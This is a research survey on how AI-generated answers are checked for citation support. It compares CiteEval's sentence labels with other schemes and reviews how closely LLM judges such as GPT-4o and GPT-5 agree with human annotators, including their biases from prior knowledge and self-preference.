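Han and colleagues are less consistent about direction. In explaining the classes, they allow a claim to rely on a citation shared at the end of a paragraph. But their formula for collecting citations looks only backwards:

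$$V_i = C_i \cup \bigcup_{k \in R_i} C_k$$

$C_i$ is the set of citations in sentence $i$, $R_i$ is the set of preceding sentences it depends on, and $V_i$ is the resulting set of citations to check. For S2 in its original place, $V_i$ is empty because S4 comes later. If S2 is moved after S5, $V_i$ contains Passage 2. Applied strictly, the formula therefore makes the result depend on sentence order, which the classes avoid.

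After a citation is borrowed from a neighbouring sentence, a language model checks whether the cited page supports the claim. Finding the right neighbouring sentence is difficult. On 131 claims that the model had correctly placed in class B or C, it chose citations with a precision of 0.71. Collecting every citation within a fixed distance of the claim found more of the right ones, with recall of up to 0.93, but also brought in many irrelevant ones.

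The classes work better for sentences that continue to report a source than for sentences that reason from it. In Han and colleagues' example, a report cites a source for the claim that some solar cells have exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence, which has no citation, attributes the increase to layers of different semiconductor materials, and the same source could well contain that explanation. The following paragraph begins by predicting that better efficiency will reduce the land needed for solar farms. Han and colleagues put this sentence in class C and check it against the same source. But a source about laboratory results may not mention land, in which case the prediction would fail the check even though it follows reasonably from the earlier sentence. CiteEval could label it Response and leave it out.

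Hirsch and colleagues treat inferences differently in two of their prompts. In their version of the six classes, a report's conclusions and findings need evidence and don't belong in class E. But they first use another prompt, adapted from LongCite, to remove sentences that need no citation. That prompt exempts inferences from earlier text, so S5 would probably be removed before classification. It also exempts an introductory sentence if the answer later discusses the same information comprehensively. S2 might qualify, since S4 and S5 give the full calculation, but CiteEval would penalise S2 for having no citation.

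CiteEval also differs from Han and colleagues on S6, which it drops and they count in part. A class F claim doesn't enter their factuality score, which is the share of claims in classes A to C that the cited sources support. It does lower their evidence coverage, which is the share of all claims that belong to those three classes. Introductions and common knowledge also lower coverage, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a report contains many unsourced facts.

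Many sentences lack a supporting citation even when neighbouring citations are counted. Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall for three open-source deep-research systems and found 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. In one AI-Q failure, the agent writing the final report paraphrased a research note about Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep most of its major holdings. The note cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter, but the report gave no citation for the claim.

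When sentences share a citation, readers also have to guess which sentences it covers. S6 comes two sentences after S4 in the same paragraph, so a reader used to shared citations might assume that Passage 2 also covers the origin of Ethernet. Hirsch and colleagues instruct their judge not to assume that a nearby citation covers a claim unless it clearly does, but a reader has to open the passage to check.

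## How far language models can be trusted to assign the labels

Human labels are expensive, so anyone with many answers to check will probably use a language model to label them. The model judge that Xu and colleagues built for CiteEval closely matches human annotators on which sentences need a citation. But whether a sentence needs one depends on whether a passage supports it, and in other studies model and human labels for support differ far more often.

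### CiteEval's judge

The judge, GPT-4o, labels all the sentences of an answer in one pass, with their citations removed. It works in order and reasons before each label, so it can use its notes on S4 when it labels S5. This should help it recognise a sum based on the prices in S4, but a mistake about S4 could also carry over.

Xu and colleagues compared the judge's labels with the human ones on 200 answers:

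| Sentences | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a citation (Retrieval) | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| N/A (Query, Response or Model) | 0.910 | 0.937 | 0.923 |
| Average | 0.951 | 0.962 | 0.957 |

The average F1 of 0.957 is for two classes rather than four, because Xu and colleagues merged Query, Response and Model, all of which CiteEval leaves out of the score. A judge's F1 on this test would therefore not fall if it labelled S6 as Response.

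Suppose that 1,000 sentences have the same 13% share of N/A sentences as the full set of annotated answers. Applying the two recall figures gives these counts:

| | Judge: Retrieval | Judge: N/A |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: Retrieval (870) | 860 | 10 |
| Humans: N/A (130) | 8 | 122 |

The judge makes fewer than 20 errors in this example, and its Cohen's kappa is about 0.92. A baseline that labels every sentence Retrieval would make 130 errors, for an accuracy of 87%. The baseline's F1 on Retrieval sentences would be 0.930, which makes the judge's 0.990 less impressive than it looks. But the baseline's F1 on N/A sentences would be 0, so its average F1 would be 0.465, far below the judge's.

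The result is somewhat uncertain because it comes from the development set, which Xu and colleagues also used to fit their rating formula. At about two sentences each, the 200 answers contain roughly 400 sentences. Only around 50 of these are N/A, so the true recall on N/A sentences could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.98.

Accuracy on the four separate labels could be much lower. The 130 N/A sentences in the example are 93 Response, 31 Model and 6 Query. If the judge labeled every N/A sentence Response, its two-class F1 would still be 0.957, but its average F1 over the four labels would be about 0.44.

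The judge does use the other labels, and Xu and colleagues report that confusion between Model and Retrieval is one of its main errors. If every error in the example were of this kind, the judge would find 23 of the 31 Model sentences and wrongly label 10 Retrieval sentences as Model. Almost a third of its Model labels would then be wrong. It would still estimate the Model share at 3.3%, close to the true 3.1%, because the errors nearly cancel out. Such a judge is more useful for estimating how many sentences came from memory than for identifying them.

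### Judging support at TREC

To choose between Model and Retrieval, the judge must decide whether any passage supports any part of the sentence. Thakur and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a similar decision, using answers to 36 questions taken from 45 entries to the 2024 TREC task. GPT-4o and human assessors rated the same sentences on TREC's scale of full, partial or no support.

For 22 of the questions, the assessors worked from scratch. These are the labels for the 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage:

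| | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | 2,752 | 1,652 | 2,338 |
| GPT-4o | 3,110 | 2,421 | 1,211 |

GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label for 56% of pairs. Chance would produce 34% agreement, so kappa is about 0.33. Most of the disagreement involved partial support. When GPT-4o chose that label, the assessor agreed only a third of the time. In 15.1% of all pairs, GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose no support.

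CiteEval's Retrieval label requires only partial support, so the relevant distinction is between partial support and none. Merging full and partial support into one class raises agreement to about 75%, but kappa only to 0.37. GPT-4o identified just 40% of the pairs that the assessors considered unsupported.

This is much worse than the same model's result on CiteEval, and the difference probably has several causes. CiteEval's judge can look for support in ten passages, and its models were told to use only those passages, so most sentences match at least one of them. At TREC, the judge had to assess one cited passage, often for a broad claim about a subjective question. CiteEval's human labels are also more dependable because each is a majority choice. The annotators' alpha of 0.980 suggests that most of the sentences were easy to label.

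GPT-4o was more successful at ranking the TREC entries. Its rankings and the assessors' had a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (identical rankings score 1), which means they put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Errors on single sentences matter less when scores are averaged, provided they affect all systems about equally.

### Which human label is correct?

For the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, and kappa to about 0.57. The assessors may have anchored on GPT-4o's label, so the increase doesn't mean that GPT-4o was more accurate. Thakur and colleagues observe that these assessors tended to agree with the model unless it had made an obvious mistake. Disagreements over partial support became less common, but the share of pairs that GPT-4o labelled fully supported and the assessor labelled unsupported stayed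 at about 6%.

The suggestions may also have helped by pointing assessors to evidence they would have missed. The experiment can't separate this from anchoring, partly because the two conditions used different questions. Researchers could test for anchoring by giving some assessors deliberately wrong suggestions and counting how often the assessors accept them.

Thakur and colleagues also had another person re-judge 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed:

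| | Chose GPT-4o's label | Chose the assessor's label | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor worked from scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Assessor saw GPT-4o's label | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors, which suggests that many of GPT-4o's apparent errors were the assessors' mistakes. Some assessors had not read carefully. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and the assessor marked this unsupported although the passage gave both ages.

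But the independent person rejected GPT-4o's label almost half the time. The sample included only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. The kappas are low partly because the independent person couldn't agree with both. The sample also can't show how often GPT-4o and the assessor agreed on a wrong label. If the independent person had accepted every label they agreed on, overall agreement in the from-scratch condition would have been about 78% with GPT-4o and 70% with the assessors. These are upper limits, and they rest on one person's judgments.

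A second model is not a good substitute for that person, because models can share a tendency, which makes their agreement weak evidence that either is right. Llama-3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o on the disagreements in the from-scratch condition, but both models chose partial support for about half of the re-judged pairs, while the independent person chose full support for half.

Human labels can differ because annotators apply different standards, as well as through carelessness. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) separates two standards that annotators can confuse: whether the reference text supports a claim, and whether the claim is true. These conflict when an answer adds a true detail that the reference doesn't contain, as in S6. An annotator who checks only for truth would accept S6, and a judge that correctly found no support would then appear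 to be wrong.

Under CiteEval's guidelines, annotators judge whether a sentence is supported rather than whether it is true. A majority vote among three annotators can correct one who is careless, but not a wrong standard that all three apply. Thakur and colleagues suspect that some assessors relied on memory when they marked unsupported sentences as fully supported.

### Five verifiers, one set of answers

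*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five verifiers, programs that decide whether a passage supports a claim. The claims came from four open models answering research questions, either alone or within one of two literature-search systems. On the same answers, the most lenient verifier judged about 3% of citations unsupported, while the strictest judged about 18% unsupported.

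They also tested the verifiers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. This test used 208 pairs of claim and passage:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's citation judge | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG | 30% | 96% |
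| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 25% | 97% |

GPT-4o rejected more than half of the supported claims here, but at TREC it found support more often than the assessors did. Researchers therefore can't correct its results by assuming it is always too lenient or always too strict.

The verifiers differ mainly in how much support they require before labelling a claim supported. Three of them, AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa, also give each claim a score. Goo and colleagues found that, for each of the three, a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one between 87% and 90% of the time. With a suitable threshold, the small model, DeBERTa, would do about as well as GPT-4o.

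Goo and colleagues conclude that strict verifiers report high rates of unsupported citations largely because they reject good ones. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the SciFact figures how large the effect is. In a sample of 300 citations from the research answers, GPT-4o flagged 20 as unsupported. It would have flagged well over 100 if it had rejected 54% of the supported ones, as it did on SciFact. The research answers must have been much easier to judge, and nobody labelled them by hand.

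In the same sample, AttrScore flagged 13 citations. Only 5 of these were among GPT-4o's 20. The two verifiers agreed on 277 of the 300 citations, or 92%, but this is mostly because both accepted nearly everything. To measure agreement on the flags alone, Goo and colleagues used

$$\frac{2 n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of citations flagged by each verifier and $n_{AB}$ is the number flagged by both. The result is 10/33, or 0.30, and the three pairs of verifiers ranged from 0.27 to 0.30. These estimates are rough. For AttrScore and GPT-4o, the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

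The same problem could affect the Model label, which is also rare. Two judges could agree on nearly every sentence and still give the Model label to mostly different sentences.

### A limit on missed errors

Goo and colleagues use split conformal prediction to set a threshold that should catch a fixed share of the unsupported citations, rather than looking for a verifier that makes no mistakes.

They start with $n$ citations that are known to be unsupported and sort their AttrScore scores from lowest to highest. If $\alpha$ is the share of errors that an operator will tolerate missing, the threshold is the score in position

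$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system flags every new citation that scores at or below this threshold.

For example, with 19 unsupported citations and a target of catching 90%, $k$ is 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. The score of a new unsupported citation could fall in any of 20 positions relative to the 19 old ones. If all positions are equally likely, the new score is no higher than the threshold with a probability of 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but a poor verifier needs a higher threshold and therefore flags more good citations too.

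A threshold calibrated on known unsupported citations can be relied on for new ones only if the new ones resemble them. The technical term is exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Goo and colleagues calibrated their threshold on questions about research papers, pairing each answer with an irrelevant passage from the same paper. AttrScore gave these mismatches an average score of 0.20. Unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages are on topic but don't support the claim, averaged 0.50. A threshold that caught 90% of the easy mismatches caught only 37% of the 71 unsupported SciFact claims.

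A new threshold based on the harder claims brings the figure back to 90%, but the system then flags about 46% of citations in the research answers. Goo and colleagues regard SciFact as close to a worst case, so the share flagged should be lower in ordinary use.

They advise operators to recalibrate by labelling at least 200 flagged citations from their own system. But flagged citations have low scores, so the sample leaves out the hard cases, the unsupported citations that the verifier missed. A random sample would avoid this bias but take much more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 of them means labelling about 4,000 citations.

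The method could also set a threshold for CiteEval's Model label if the judge gave a score instead of a category. It would need many sentences that people had labelled Model, but the 1,200 annotated answers probably contain only about 75.

### Tests of other judges

Some studies have tested judges newer than GPT-4o (2024). In a study of deep-research systems, Hirsch and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort sentences into six classes: no citation needed, no issues, and four kinds of error (hallucination, reliance on uncited information, no citation and insufficient citations). Two people labelled each of 50 sentences, and a third settled any disagreements. GPT-5 mini matched the final label on 76% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the two people.

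That puts the judge close to human level on a difficult task, but 50 sentences is a small sample. The true match rate could be from about 63% to 86%, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.71 may be due to chance. All the sentences also came from one system, AI-Q.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, checked 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Two annotators labelled separate samples of about 100 claims each:

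| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotator 1 | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Agreement with annotator 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

These figures are much higher than the 56% at TREC, partly because there were only two classes. The two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. Over the full set, all three judges gave the same verdict on 87.7% of claims, but the share each judge labelled unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, mainly because it flagged more claims as overstated.

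The samples make it hard to tell how many unsupported claims the judges missed. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello chose the samples so that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged about half of the claims as unsupported, whereas the judges flagged a far smaller share of the full set. In Annotator 2's sample, the annotator agreed with Gemini 3 Flash on 46 of the 51 claims it had flagged and on all 50 it had labeled "supported".

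Suppose Gemini 3 Flash flags 50 of every 1,000 claims as unsupported. By this annotator's standard, about 45 of those flags would be right. Finding no errors in a sample of 50 accepted claims still allows an error rate of up to about 6%, or some 55 missed claims among the 950 accepted. The model's recall on unsupported claims could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 100%. Checking several hundred accepted claims would narrow this range considerably.

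Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, report some of the best results for a judge, using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. The model performed five classification tasks, including rating on a five-level scale how faithfully a sentence reflects its cited page. For each dimension tested, the researchers compared the model's labels with the majority label of three people on 200 examples. Kappa ranged from 0.788 to 0.879 across the tasks.

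Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the figure for TREC. The majority vote and the material probably both helped. Seo and colleagues found that most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated, so partial support, which caused most of the disagreement at TREC, was comparatively rare.

These tests all involve support, but the judges had different decisions to make:

| Study | Judge | Decision | Result against human labels |
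|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Does the sentence need a citation? | F1 of 0.957 |
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | Does one passage support it fully, partially or not at all? | 56% agreement |
| Goo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Does the passage support a scientific claim? | Accepted 46% of supported claims and rejected 92% of unsupported ones |
| Hirsch and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Which of six classes fits the sentence? | Kappa of 0.62 |
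| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 | Does the video support the claim? | 82–95% agreement |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Five tasks, including how faithful the sentence is to its source | Kappa of 0.788 to 0.879 |

Only CiteEval's judge assigns the labels Query, Retrieval, Response and Model, and its headline figure merges three of them. The other studies mainly help estimate how reliably a judge can separate Retrieval from Model. They offer little evidence about Response, because their judges compare a sentence with one source and don't have to decide whether the sentence follows from an earlier one. They also don't test the rule about later text.

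### When the judge already knows the fact

A judge's verdict on S6 depends on the passages in the prompt and on what the judge learned in training, which probably includes the origin of Ethernet. Suppose the search had returned a passage about Xerox selling Ethernet equipment. The passage wouldn't support S6, but the judge might supply the missing fact from its training and choose Retrieval.

Telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge only partly solves the problem, because it needs some background knowledge to understand a passage at all. CiteEval's definition of the Model label also excludes anything a reader could "reasonably" infer, which leaves room for outside knowledge. Hirsch and colleagues' prompt for checking support forbids using information from outside the documents, but CiteEval's labelling prompt has no such instruction.

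The risk should be greatest for Model sentences, because the facts that one model recalls from training are often facts that the judge has learned too. This would produce the confusion between Model and Retrieval that Xu and colleagues found, although they did not test this explanation.

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes a test close to this situation. The researchers took pairs in which a premise entailed a hypothesis and replaced each premise with a random one, so the correct answer was always "not entailed". The models wrongly answered "entailed" more often when they had separately judged the hypothesis to be true. This is direct evidence that a model can treat a known fact as supported by an unrelated text, but the models tested are now several years old.

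Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges, including GPT-5. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers replaced some references with false ones. In one case, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o marked the candidate incorrect because the real answer is Shere Khan.

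The table gives error rates for SciQ, a set of science questions, when the false answers were plausible ones:

| Judge | Accepted a false answer, true reference | Accepted the true answer, false reference | Rejected a false answer that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0% | 36.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 30.6% | 59.2% | 2.7% |
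| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 1.7% | 5.8% | 2.8% |

The middle column shows the case closest to a judge reading a fact it already knows into a passage. The first column is needed for comparison because some judges accept almost anything that resembles the reference. Every judge in the table accepted a mismatched answer more often when that answer was true. The increase was large for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, and small for GPT-5.

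The last column shows the opposite error, in which the judge rejects a match because the answer contradicts what it learned in training. In CiteEval, this could happen if a model accurately repeated a mistake from a passage. The sentence should be labelled Retrieval, but the judge might label it Model because the statement is false. GPT-4o, the model that CiteEval uses, made this error in 39.5% of cases. The figure rose to 86.0% when the false answer was picked at random from the same dataset.

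To test whether a judge's own knowledge caused the problem, Lee and colleagues took questions the judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answers as the false references. The judge then graded almost as accurately as it did with the true references. The problem was worse for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Better prompts helped only partly. On SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy was 48.7 percentage points lower with random false references than with true ones. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference cut the gap to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason before answering widened the gap to 66.2. When the false references were plausible, reasoning reduced the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points. CiteEval's judge also reasons before assigning each label, and errors in real passages are usually plausible, so reasoning probably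 helps the judge more than it hurts.

GPT-5's results suggest that replacing the judge is more effective than rewording its prompt. But Lee and colleagues tested short answers against references that contradicted them, whereas a typical Model sentence adds something that the passages don't mention. A closer test would use pairs of similar sentences, one stating a well-known fact and the other an invented one. CiteEval's judge would label each sentence given passages that mention neither fact. If it chose Retrieval more often for the well-known facts, its own knowledge would be affecting the labels.

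Judges may also be too lenient towards answers from the same model. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) evaluates systems that use a language model to fill in missing facts in a database. DeepSeek-V3 judged 33.7% of the facts added by a DeepSeek-based system to be faithful, whereas Qwen2.5-7B accepted 14.13% of the same facts. When the system used Qwen instead, Qwen was the more lenient judge, so the difference wasn't just because DeepSeek was more lenient in general.

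In CiteEval, GPT-4o graded its own work when it judged some of the answers. A judge from another company avoids this problem, but its memory may still contain the fact that Ethernet came from Xerox PARC.
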